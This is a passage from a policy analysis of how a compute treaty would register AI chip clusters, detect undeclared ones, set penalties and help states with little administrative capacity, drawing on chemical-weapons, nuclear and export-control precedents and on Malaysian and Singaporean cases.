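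Cankaya and colleagues designed their method to check how chips are used rather than to check inventories. Their device would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and fingerprint all the traffic. An auditor could later select some fingerprints and have the original data checked in a secure facility, but would not read the data directly. The operator would have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They explicitly do not try to prevent undeclared computers.

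Sealed inventories would prevent the treaty body from seeing that the same serial number appeared in two countries' registers, or from comparing the registers with chip makers' sales records. To allow these checks, the authorities could fingerprint each serial number separately using a shared secret key, so that identical numbers produced identical strings. However, serial numbers often follow a pattern, so anyone who obtained the key could guess numbers and test them against the strings. The draft treaty also requires states to hand over the serial numbers themselves where available, so negotiators would have to change that rule before any state could file sealed ones.

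### How much to tell the public

Researchers and campaigners want more than national totals. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that "public information is extremely limited" and that estimating anything takes great effort. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance's *EU EED Comments on Delegated Act* called for the release of detailed environmental data so that outside groups could do research and hold operators accountable.

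Under a compute treaty, publishing a list of declared sites could also help the authority find undeclared ones. A journalist or an electrician who knew of a large AI hall missing from the list could report it. Outsiders could not make this check with only a sealed fingerprint.

Companies can reply that the list would also help attackers, and that nobody can take back a leaked or published figure. These arguments are persuasive for small sites, since a hospital with three AI servers gains nothing from appearing on a public map. They are weaker for a 30-megawatt building that neighbors can see and the planning office has already discussed in public. A reasonable rule would be to publish the operator, municipality and approximate capacity of each non-military site above perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents.

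In a country with few operators, even a national total can reveal an operator's confidential capacity. Suppose a country had only two large clusters, owned by competitors, and published a total of 40,000 H100-equivalents. If one owner had 16,000, it could subtract them from the total and learn that its competitor had 24,000. If the country instead published a range, such as 25,000 to 50,000, that owner could infer only that its competitor had between 9,000 and 34,000.

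## Detecting and punishing failure to declare

A declaration can be late, incomplete, false or missing. Suppose Hall A's declaration is due on March 31. If the owner files on April 9, the state may still meet its own deadline for reporting to the treaty body. If the form arrives on time without the interconnect speeds, an official can ask for them. If the form lists 14,000 chips when the hall holds 16,000, the state passes a false figure to the treaty body. If the owner files nothing, officials may not know that the hall has a cluster to report.

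The law also has to distinguish mistakes from lies, although a clerk who accidentally submits last quarter's spreadsheet and a manager who deliberately leaves out 2,000 chips can report the same wrong number. Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions, so a company whose errors always understate its cluster's size deserves further investigation.

### Finding undeclared clusters

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities learn of violations of the EU's AI Act from companies' mandatory filings, alerts from outsiders and their own investigations. Filings are little help in catching a company that never files, so a national authority has to compare the declarations it receives with records that others keep.

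Chip sales are the best place to start looking for undeclared clusters. Suppose sales and customs records show that 60,000 H100s have entered a country and 5,000 have left, and that the treaty body has certified the destruction of 1,000. If operators have declared 50,000, then 4,000 are unaccounted for. Some will be in groups too small to require declaration. For the rest, the authority can look up the serial numbers in the sellers' records and write to the buyers.

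*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, but delivery papers, landlords' tenant lists and applications for grid connections can help locate them. Officials can also check the claims that lenders often register on chips they have financed.

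Britain makes such searches easier for chemicals by also collecting data on amounts below the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds. In 2025, 253 organizations supplied figures on these smaller amounts, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). A compute authority could ask anyone who buys one eight-chip server to register a name and address, so that it knows who might soon cross a 16-chip threshold.

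Satellite images mainly help detect large sites. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible from outside with the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for a government searching its own territory.

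| H100-equivalents | Visible from outside | Very useful methods | Target for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews, inspections, satellite images | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews, inspections | Day 10 |
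| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-meter container | Mandatory reporting, interviews, inspections, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Day 100 |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Year 2 |

Both papers estimate that detection is fairly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult below 100. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They add that someone who actively hid a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

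Power records may also miss smaller sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart think is probably too little to give away a secret data center. But they were considering governments that cheat. Companies generally have fewer ways to hide a data center, are more law-abiding and are more likely to employ someone who will report a violation.

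Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners of small clusters to hand over their chips or move them to a monitored building. Governments could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for an undeclared site. Police could run sting operations, posing as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. These methods matter because smuggling is already substantial. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

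The draft treaty conflicts with its accompanying timetable. Article V requires a full register within 120 days, but under the timetable the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would continue into the second year. A state could therefore file on time, in good faith, and still omit many small clusters. The treaty should let the state add them later without treating each correction as a breach.

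Whistleblowers can reveal sites of any size, though Scher and colleagues rate them as only somewhat useful in a domestic search. Baker and colleagues note that their usefulness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Hall A needs electricians, technicians and accountants, while two people could install a server in Hall B. Rewards would help persuade people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On the same terms, a $10 million fine for hiding a cluster would earn the informant $1 million to $3 million.

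The authority should also audit some declared sites at random. If it visited only sites with suspicious records, an operator could avoid inspection by keeping its false figures consistent.

### From a letter to a prison sentence

Most cases should end with a notice to correct, a letter that explains what is wrong and gives the company perhaps 15 days to fix it. Fines would begin if the company missed that deadline.

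A fixed fine is simple, but a company that has paid it has no further reason to file. A daily fine keeps up the pressure unless its cap is too low. For example, eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists a fine for late reports in American trade statistics of up to $1,740 a day, capped at $17,412 in total. A company fined at the maximum rate reaches the cap in about ten days and pays nothing more for further delay.

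Fines can also scale with the size of the company or of the offense. A percentage of turnover hurts a large cloud provider, but a financing vehicle that owns chips may have little revenue, so the law would have to use the turnover of the whole corporate group. A percentage of the undeclared chips' value is easier to justify. At the draft treaty's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 2,000 hidden chips are worth $62.5 million, and a 10 percent fine would be $6.25 million. A Hall B tenant that hid one eight-chip server would owe $25,000.

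A government can also withhold permissions. Under Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, the national authority may impose a five-year licensing ban on anyone who runs an unlicensed chemical facility. A compute authority could refuse permission to install more chips or expand a grid connection. Cutting off the existing power supply is riskier, because if both halls of the example campus share one connection, the 20 tenants in Hall B would lose power for an offense in Hall A. Ordering the owner to switch off only the undeclared chips would be fairer.

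The officer who signs the declaration should face personal penalties for knowingly making a false one. Under American law, a chief executive or finance chief who knowingly certifies a false company financial report can already go to prison for up to ten years. No officer can count 16,000 chips alone every 90 days, so an honest officer who made reasonable checks should have a defense. The law should also require a senior signatory, because companies will otherwise give the job to someone junior.

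Criminal charges suit deceit better than late reporting. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes this distinction. A company that ignores an official request for information "without reasonable excuse" can be fined, and a person who knowingly gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years. The act also lets a minister require companies of a certain kind to identify themselves, with the same penalties for failing to respond or lying. This covers companies that officials don't know about and so could not send a request to.

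The American chemical rules are weaker against carelessness because even civil fines require a "willful" failure, according to eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*. A company that never checked whether it had to file might escape punishment. Botswana is much harsher. Missing the annual declaration of Schedule 3 transfers carries up to five years in prison, and the maximum is no lower for a form that is merely late. Prosecutors may hesitate to use such a severe law against an importer who forgot to file.

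### How large the penalties are now

Congress set the maximum chemical-weapons fines at $25,000 for inspection offenses and $5,000 for record-keeping offenses, according to PolicyRisk's *§6761 Penalties*. Inflation adjustments have since nearly doubled both. The 2025 amounts still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the release of the price data needed to adjust them, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

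The German figures below come from Sauter Cumulus' *Factsheet EnEfG* (2024) and concern duties related to energy reporting, not the annual data-center report. The April 2026 amendment draft would leave the section on fines unchanged but raise the coverage threshold for data centers from 300 to 500 kilowatts. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the European AI figures.

| Law | Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | Maximum fine for false information or obstruction | Longest prison term |
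|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical-weapons statute | $9,624 for each missing report or record | $48,119 for each day of blocking an inspection | 1 year |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act | No fixed limit in the higher courts | No fixed limit in the higher courts | 2 years, for knowingly false answers |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | €100,000 for lacking a required management system; €50,000 for missing energy-saving plans | No separate figure | None |
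| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for high-risk systems | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | None |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | None |
| US export controls | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction | The same | 20 years |

The EU AI Act also sets higher fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, for prohibited uses of AI. Its lowest fines are for misleading information, which makes sense in a law mainly about how AI systems behave. Under a compute register, an operator's main duty is to provide information, so a false declaration should carry the largest fine.

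### The deterrence sum

A company that cares only about money will stay silent if silence is worth more than the fine it can expect. To deter it, a government needs:

fine > gain from silence ÷ chance of detection

Suppose an operator would gain $2 million by not declaring a cluster, perhaps by avoiding monitoring costs and keeping its plans from competitors. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the fine must exceed $10 million ($2 million ÷ 0.2) for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

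Hall A's chips cost about $500 million at the 2025 price, so $10 million is 2 percent of their value, while the original American inspection fine of $25,000 is 0.005 percent. Today's fine for a missing report is about $9,625, so an operator with a 20 percent chance of being caught would expect to pay $1,925. Even if charged daily, the $48,119 fine would take 208 days to reach $10 million, and the American rules charge it daily only when someone blocks an inspection.

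Better detection allows smaller fines. If the chance of catching Hall A's owner rose to 50 percent, a fine above $4 million would be enough. For very small clusters, the same calculation can produce disproportionately large fines. If a Hall B tenant saved $5,000 by not declaring and had a 2 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $250,000, roughly the price of its server. At that size, a short, easy form would probably improve compliance more than a huge fine.

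An operator can also gain much more than $2 million by not declaring a cluster. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that AI developers may rationally break disclosure rules if disclosure would expose them to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. It cites a Californian law on training data whose likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Similarly, an operator with 2,000 smuggled chips would rather pay a small fine for not filing than declare their serial numbers and risk an export-control prosecution.

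This model leaves out several things, including reputation, which can matter more than the fine. If the developer renting 4,000 chips in Hall A left after a scandal, the owner would lose about $70 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, whereas a shell company with no other customers would not risk such a loss.

Operators also deal with the authority repeatedly. If the chance of detection is 20 percent each year, a hidden cluster has a 67 percent chance of being found within five years. Over that period, its owner would have to sign a false form or ignore a deadline about 20 times, which would make it hard to claim an innocent mistake. But a prohibited training run could finish long before anyone found the cluster.

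If officials checked 5,000 honest operators and wrongly accused 1 percent, 50 companies would each face a possible $10 million fine. Landlords might then refuse to house AI chips. Large fines should therefore require strong evidence of deliberate concealment, and fines for carelessness should be much smaller.

A fine does little to deter a company that can't pay it, such as a financing vehicle that owes $10 million but has only $1 million in the bank and has pledged its chips to a lender. The law could make the ultimate parent company pay, or give the government a claim on undeclared chips that ranks ahead of the lender's. The second option would give lenders a reason to check that their borrowers had declared their chips.

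No fine is likely to stop a developer that expects a prohibited model to be worth billions, so the authority also needs the power to switch off the chips. Domestic penalties are useless if the government itself wants the cluster hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate with verification itself a violation, so that other states would not first have to prove what the refusal concealed.

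### Enforcement in practice

The British chemical system appears to run with very little punishment. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero deals with about 350 organizations a year, and its report for 2025 mentions no fines or prosecutions. Britain met all its deadlines with the OPCW that year, and five international inspections left no issues unresolved.

This probably reflects good compliance, but the report does not estimate how many companies fail to file. The number declaring large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. Plant closures may well explain the decline, but an official who looked only at the totals could not tell a closed plant from one whose owner had stopped filing.

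Regulators are often lenient with a first offense. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that severe penalties for isolated failures are hard to justify because no system of rules can prevent every failure. Leniency is sensible for most paperwork, but a single hidden cluster the size of Hall A could defeat the purpose of the draft treaty.

Penalties under American export controls are much larger. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. By the deterrence calculation, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. The settlement let Seagate pay over five years and required audits of its export compliance. A compute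 authority could use similar terms for a company that had hidden chips but could still be a reliable operator.

Export officials have also pursued AI chip smuggling. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said people in the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. An inspector checking a declaration should therefore read serial numbers electronically from the chips rather than trust the labels.

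### Credit for coming forward

Under the bureau's penalty guidelines, a company that discloses its own violation can have the starting figure for its fine halved. Since 2024 the guidelines have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A week after hiring outside lawyers, the chemical supplier MilliporeSigma reported that an employee was helping to divert products to China. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the company in May 2024. Prosecutors charged the employee and a buyer instead.

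India's 2025 governance guidelines go further by separating reports to a national AI incident database from any threat of penalty, and a proposal for its financial sector recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Complete immunity suits a database meant for learning from accidents, but in a compute register it would let an operator hide chips for years and escape punishment by confessing the day before an inspection. The penalty discount for confessing should therefore shrink the longer the operator waits and disappear once the authority has contacted it.

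Regulators should treat first filings more leniently, because many operators will never have counted their chips in H100-equivalents. An amnesty could waive fines for late or mistaken declarations during the law's first six months, but it should not cover deliberately false declarations or prohibited training.

American tax law shows that an amnesty works best alongside a credible threat. Between 2009 and 2018, more than 56,000 taxpayers used voluntary programs to disclose foreign accounts and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. The first program opened soon after the Swiss bank UBS agreed to give the US government customers' names. A compute authority could similarly collect chip makers' sales records before offering an amnesty, and tell buyers it has them.

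Smuggled chips would complicate any amnesty, because declaring them could expose their owner to prosecution for smuggling. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a gambler's conviction for failing to register and pay a gambling tax, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution for gambling. Companies cannot use this defense, but an individual who owns a cluster might. The law could bar prosecutors from using a first declaration as evidence of an earlier smuggling offense, but let them use evidence from other sources.

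### Hearings and appeals

In an American chemical case, the State Department sends the company a notice listing the alleged violations and the proposed fine. The company has 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and another 30 to answer the charges. The judge treats any allegation the company does not deny as admitted. If the company never replies, the fine becomes final and it loses its right to appeal. Otherwise it can ask the Secretary of State to review the judge's decision and can take the final order to a federal appeals court within 30 days. It can also settle at several stages, although a settlement ends the right to appeal.

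These steps would usually take longer than the draft treaty's 90-day filing cycle. An operator that disputes whether its cluster is covered should have to file under protest in the meantime, and should get the form back if it wins. The government could collect the fine after the appeal, but it should be able to immediately ask a judge to forbid the operator from moving the chips.

Courts would scrutinize fines of $10 million more closely than fines of $9,624. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to ordinary reporting duties, but Congress could avoid the question by sending the largest cases to a regular federal court.

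The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States in 1994 with $357,144 in cash, and the government sought to keep all of it. The money was lawful, and his only crime was failing to report it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate. Confiscating $500 million in lawfully bought chips because Hall A's owner had failed to file a form would invite the same objection. A fine of 2 percent of their value would be much easier to defend, and the government could reserve confiscation for chips smuggled or used in a prohibited training run.

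## Helping states with little administrative capacity to comply

A state needs a statute, an office to apply it and staff who know what an AI chip is before it can conduct audits, impose fines or hear appeals. Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack some of the equivalent laws, offices or expertise for chemicals, and an AI treaty with wide membership would probably have the same problem.

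### The chemical record after 28 years

By July 31, 2025, 192 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members, all but Somalia, had a national authority, according to the OPCW. Members have taken much longer to pass laws to implement the convention.

| Number of states reporting | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing legislation of some kind | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| All the basic measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
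| No legislation, or no information about it | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Full rules for declarations from ordinary organic chemical factories | 96 | 113 | 118 |
| Full powers for inspectors to enter plants | 95 | 114 | 118 |

The basic measures are the minimum for a state that has no chemical plants to declare. They include prohibitions, penalties, reports on trade in listed chemicals and a power to issue regulations. Since 2013 the number of states with all of them has grown by about two a year. At that pace, it would take more than 30 years for the remaining 63 states to adopt them all.

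All 23 Eastern European members have the full set of laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. Poverty is only part of the explanation, because Iceland, Andorra and San Marino also have incomplete laws.

Governments supply these figures themselves, and the OPCW generally leaves a state's status unchanged if it doesn't answer. Kiribati and Niue are counted as having complete legislation based on updates from 2010, three years before the present criteria existed. Only 9 of the 27 states with no reported law answered the 2025 questionnaire, down from 14 of 29 the year before. Some states that did answer described weaker laws than they had reported earlier, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The survey also can't show whether companies obey a law. An AI treaty body should ask for the text of each statute and also how many declarations each authority received and how many sites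 it visited.

The OPCW gives mostly mundane reasons why some states have not passed the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Other business seems more urgent, or an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the convention. Ministries disagree, or pass rules without telling the national authority. Trained officials leave without handing over usable files, and a few governments have nobody able to draft the law. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their earlier drafts and are starting again.

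### What the action plan and legal assistance achieved

In October 2003, members adopted an action plan that called on every state to set up a national authority and pass legislation by November 2005, and offered help to governments that asked for it. Many states missed the deadline. Between 2004 and 2009, members adopted five more decisions encouraging states to help each other, the last of which also requested annual progress reports.

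The plan probably helped nearly all members appoint national authorities, since a government can do this by decree. Its effect on legislation is harder to judge because the deadline, publicity and legal help began at the same time and applied to every member, leaving no comparison group. The OPCW also replaced its criteria in 2013 because members considered the old ones ineffective, so earlier and later counts are not comparable.

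The OPCW's more recent help has been practical. In the year to July 2025, it reviewed the draft or existing laws of six states and held a conference with role-playing exercises for 23 African states. It also invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague. Experienced national authorities exchanged visits with newer ones, pairing India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala.

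The Philippines and Samoa joined the list of states with complete legislation that year. The OPCW attributes Samoa's addition partly to its own closer contact with Pacific governments. Two states is a small gain for one year, though a law can take several years to pass after lawyers finish drafting it.

A model compute law would save months of drafting and reduce technical mistakes, such as confusing an H100's advertised speed with the speed that counts toward TPP, but it wouldn't get the bill onto a parliament's agenda, which is the main obstacle. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft in preparation. An AI treaty could press governments when they care most, by admitting a hub state such as Singapore only after it has submitted its law. States with few chips could have more time.

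### How many states have anything to declare

AI computing is much more concentrated than the chemical industry. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found specialized AI data centers in 32 countries, about one in six. By that count, roughly 160 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members could report having none if they joined an AI treaty.

But the Oxford study covered large cloud companies' facilities, and a treaty may also cover much smaller ones. At the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a country with a single university cluster would need a statute, an authority and regular filings. At a threshold of 1,000, most such countries would have nothing to report. The threshold therefore matters more to a small administration than any training program.

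A state with no covered clusters would file a nil return, a short statement that it has nothing to declare. The return is useful only if someone has checked for clusters. Customs officers in a small country could check imports of servers, and the treaty body could compare the return with exporters' records. If Taiwan reported shipping 400 AI chips to a country that had filed a nil return, the treaty body would know to question that country first.

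### The hub states

Estimates of the size of Malaysia's data-center industry differ almost fiftyfold. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research office AMRO, lists 54 existing data centers with about 505 megawatts of capacity. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* reports that the property company JLL estimated about 1,025 megawatts were operating at the end of 2025 and expected roughly 2,100 a year later. In October 2026, Parliament heard that data centers had approval for 12,300 megawatts of electricity supply, but that the sector's maximum demand should reach only 8,390 by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Two weeks later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts,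 according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from counting different things. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, so some may be little more than a plot of land. A former project manager also told Mustaffa that operators may reserve more electricity than they use, because locking in the price could save them more than the penalty costs. An official writing a national declaration would still have to start from these numbers. A 10 percent error in JLL's forecast is about 210 megawatts, enough to power some 165,000 H100s if all of it went to AI.

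Malaysia has administrators who could do the work. The OPCW counts the country's chemical weapons legislation as complete, and Malaysia's national authority was experienced enough to advise Sri Lanka's. For data centers, however, the trade and digital ministries, the investment agency, planners and utilities share responsibility, and telecommunications law also applies, according to Conventus Law. A task force has coordinated these bodies since February 2025. The Vibes' *Govt to roll out national data centre framework by Oct* reports that the task force made the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) the central office for approving new data centers and expansions.

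Malaysia lacks legal authority over the chips in its data centers. On November 12, 2026, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. Applicants for new sites would disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Reporters asked him about Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed, which faces allegations that it channeled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, he replied, "I cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

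Twelve days later the United States put Speedmatrix and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Mustaffa reports that the Malaysian trade ministry then had MIDA tell data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The American list produced a quicker response than Malaysia's own law could. But the job was awkward for MIDA, which exists to attract investors. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 123.5 billion ringgit ($30 billion). Because of this conflict, a different office should probably run a compute register.

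Malaysia's planned data-center bill, aimed mainly at energy, water and local economic benefit, should reach the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). Until then, the government could use powers it already has. Its electricity supply agreements require data centers to declare their demand each year, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*, and it could add a clause requiring a chip inventory. Malaysia also offers data centers tax allowances worth 60 to 100 percent of qualifying capital spending. The conditions for these allowances now concern efficiency and sustainability, but the government could add a compute declaration. Neither method would reach an operator that already had its power contract and didn't want a tax break.

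The work would require fewer staff than the size of the industry suggests. Suppose all 117 sites were running and each filed about four times a year. If an official spent a day checking each filing, and a team of two spent three days inspecting each site once a year, the work would occupy five or six people full time. Buildings with many tenants would take more time. An office of 15 to 20, including lawyers, engineers and managers, might be enough, but it would have to compete with data centers for the engineers.

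Singapore is closer to having a suitable regulator. It has more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity in over 70 data centers, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore announces plans to tighten data centre rules*. Its draft Digital Infrastructure Bill would license every data center of 3 megawatts or more, wherever the operator is based. Breaking the rules could cost an operator S$1 million or 10 percent of its Singapore turnover, whichever is greater, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*. The bill concerns resilience and efficiency, not chips, but a regulator that can withdraw a license can usually get operators to answer requests for information. The 3-megawatt threshold would still leave out sites with up to about 2,350 H100s. Operators had also already asked during the July consultation for more time to meet the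 energy rules, as Lee (2026) reports in *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*.

Ireland is a rich country with a stable civil service, yet it struggled to collect the first round of EU energy reports. Its statistics office calculates from meter records that data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. Part of the government therefore already knows which connections belong to data centers, although individual readings are confidential.

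Ireland's experience with privacy law is more encouraging. Because Google, Meta and others have their European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish data protection office became their main regulator in the EU. It grew from about 30 employees in 2014 to more than 200 in 2023, the year it fined Meta €1.2 billion. Regulators elsewhere in Europe often complained that it was slow and lenient, and a joint European board overruled it in several large cases, including the Meta case. A hub state can build a serious authority within a decade, but it may need outsiders with the power to make it enforce the rules more firmly.

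In the Gulf, a regulator's independence is a bigger problem than its budget. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The chairman of G42, the company building it, is the UAE's national security adviser. The Emirates can afford excellent engineers, but a junior official might hesitate to report that such a company had left 2,000 chips off its form. Regular visits from the treaty body would help more there than a training course.

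### Labeling countries as a diversion risk

American officials have so far relied on pressure, mainly through the November 2026 export rule. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil for a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The bureau also doesn't show how much smuggling would fall under more licensing compared with better enforcement of the old rules.

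The governments reacted differently. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that use their links with the country to evade other states' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised to examine data centers more closely, and Indonesia asked its industry for comments. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on December 1 that he would accept American conditions on American companies but not on investors from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Five days later he told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effect on tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

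Anwar's distinction would not work in a treaty register, which has to include every owner's chips. But his objection suggests that a hub state will accept a common rule more easily than one written in Washington.

The risk label has a weakness as a way to improve administration, because a government that doesn't know why it is on the list can't tell what would get it off. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, avoids this problem by agreeing on a plan of specific improvements with each country it places on its public "grey list" for weak controls. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024. An AI treaty body could similarly publish the share of operators that file reports, the share of imported chips that officials have traced and the number of sites they have visited.

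An on-site inspection prompted by outside pressure has also proved useful. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without graphics processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there.

### Lighter rules for states with few chips

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known example of simplified rules, and they also show the risks of such rules. Since the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered a "small quantities protocol" to states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The original version suspended most reporting and inspection. A state didn't have to send the agency an opening inventory, and it had to describe a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived.

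The IAEA's small quantities protocol spared dozens of governments much pointless paperwork, but it left the agency unable to check whether a state still qualified. In 2005 the agency's governing board called the protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and adopted a stricter text, which requires an initial inventory and early notice of any planned facility, and restores the agency's right to inspect. Because each existing protocol was an agreement with one state, the IAEA had to persuade the holders individually, and some still have the old text. Saudi Arabia obtained the original version in 2005, just before the change, and kept it until the end of 2024 while it built a research reactor.

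An AI treaty could let a state with no covered clusters file one nil return a year, with customs figures attached, and require it to pass only a short law that obliges importers and owners to report. The treaty body should keep the right to visit these states. The lighter rules should be part of the treaty itself, so that members can tighten them for everyone at once.

The timing of the exemption would need more care than in the nuclear case, because a reactor takes years to build, whereas an aircraft can bring in a thousand chips in a day. The exemption should therefore end when anyone in the country signs an order that would create a covered cluster. Otherwise, clusters would be easiest to hide in the states with the lightest reporting requirements.

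### Sharing staff, offices and costs

Neighboring states could share an authority. Six small Caribbean countries have done this for aviation safety since 2004, because none of them has enough aircraft to justify a full team of inspectors. A regional compute office could employ a few good engineers, whereas six national offices would struggle to hire one each. Every member would still have to pass a law giving the office power to demand records and enter buildings.

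A joint office suits states with few clusters better than it suits competing hubs. One shared by Singapore and Malaysia could see when chips moved between the two countries, but both governments want the same investors and might not trust a shared register. They could start by exchanging chip serial numbers.

Fees on operators would pay for an authority in a hub state. If Malaysia's office cost $2 million a year, spread over JLL's forecast of 2,100 megawatts, the charge would be about $950 per megawatt. The 30-megawatt example campus would pay less than $29,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of its chips. The money should go to the treasury or a protected fund, since an office whose budget depended on keeping data centers in the country might be reluctant to upset their operators. A state with no data centers would have no fees to collect, so the treaty body would have to pay for that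 state's training and software.

The treaty body could also lend staff. A visiting engineer can teach local officials to read serial numbers and spot an implausible power figure, but can't fine anyone, and takes their expertise with them when they leave. The treaty body would also have a conflict of interest if it helped write a declaration and later checked it, so its advisers and inspectors should belong to separate teams.

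Software may be a cheaper way to deal with staff turnover. Since 2020, the OPCW has run an online system that stores each state's earlier answers about its laws, and 40 percent of submissions came through it in 2025. With a similar system for compute, a new official could open the last declaration and see what had changed since.

Reports from parent companies could shorten the work further. If the home governments of Amazon, Microsoft and other large investors sent Malaysia a list of those companies' data halls there, its authority could start with a partly completed register and concentrate on local landlords. But a weak authority might copy the list without visiting any of the halls, and then a match between the two sets of figures would not show that either was accurate.

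### Whether strict rules drive data centers away

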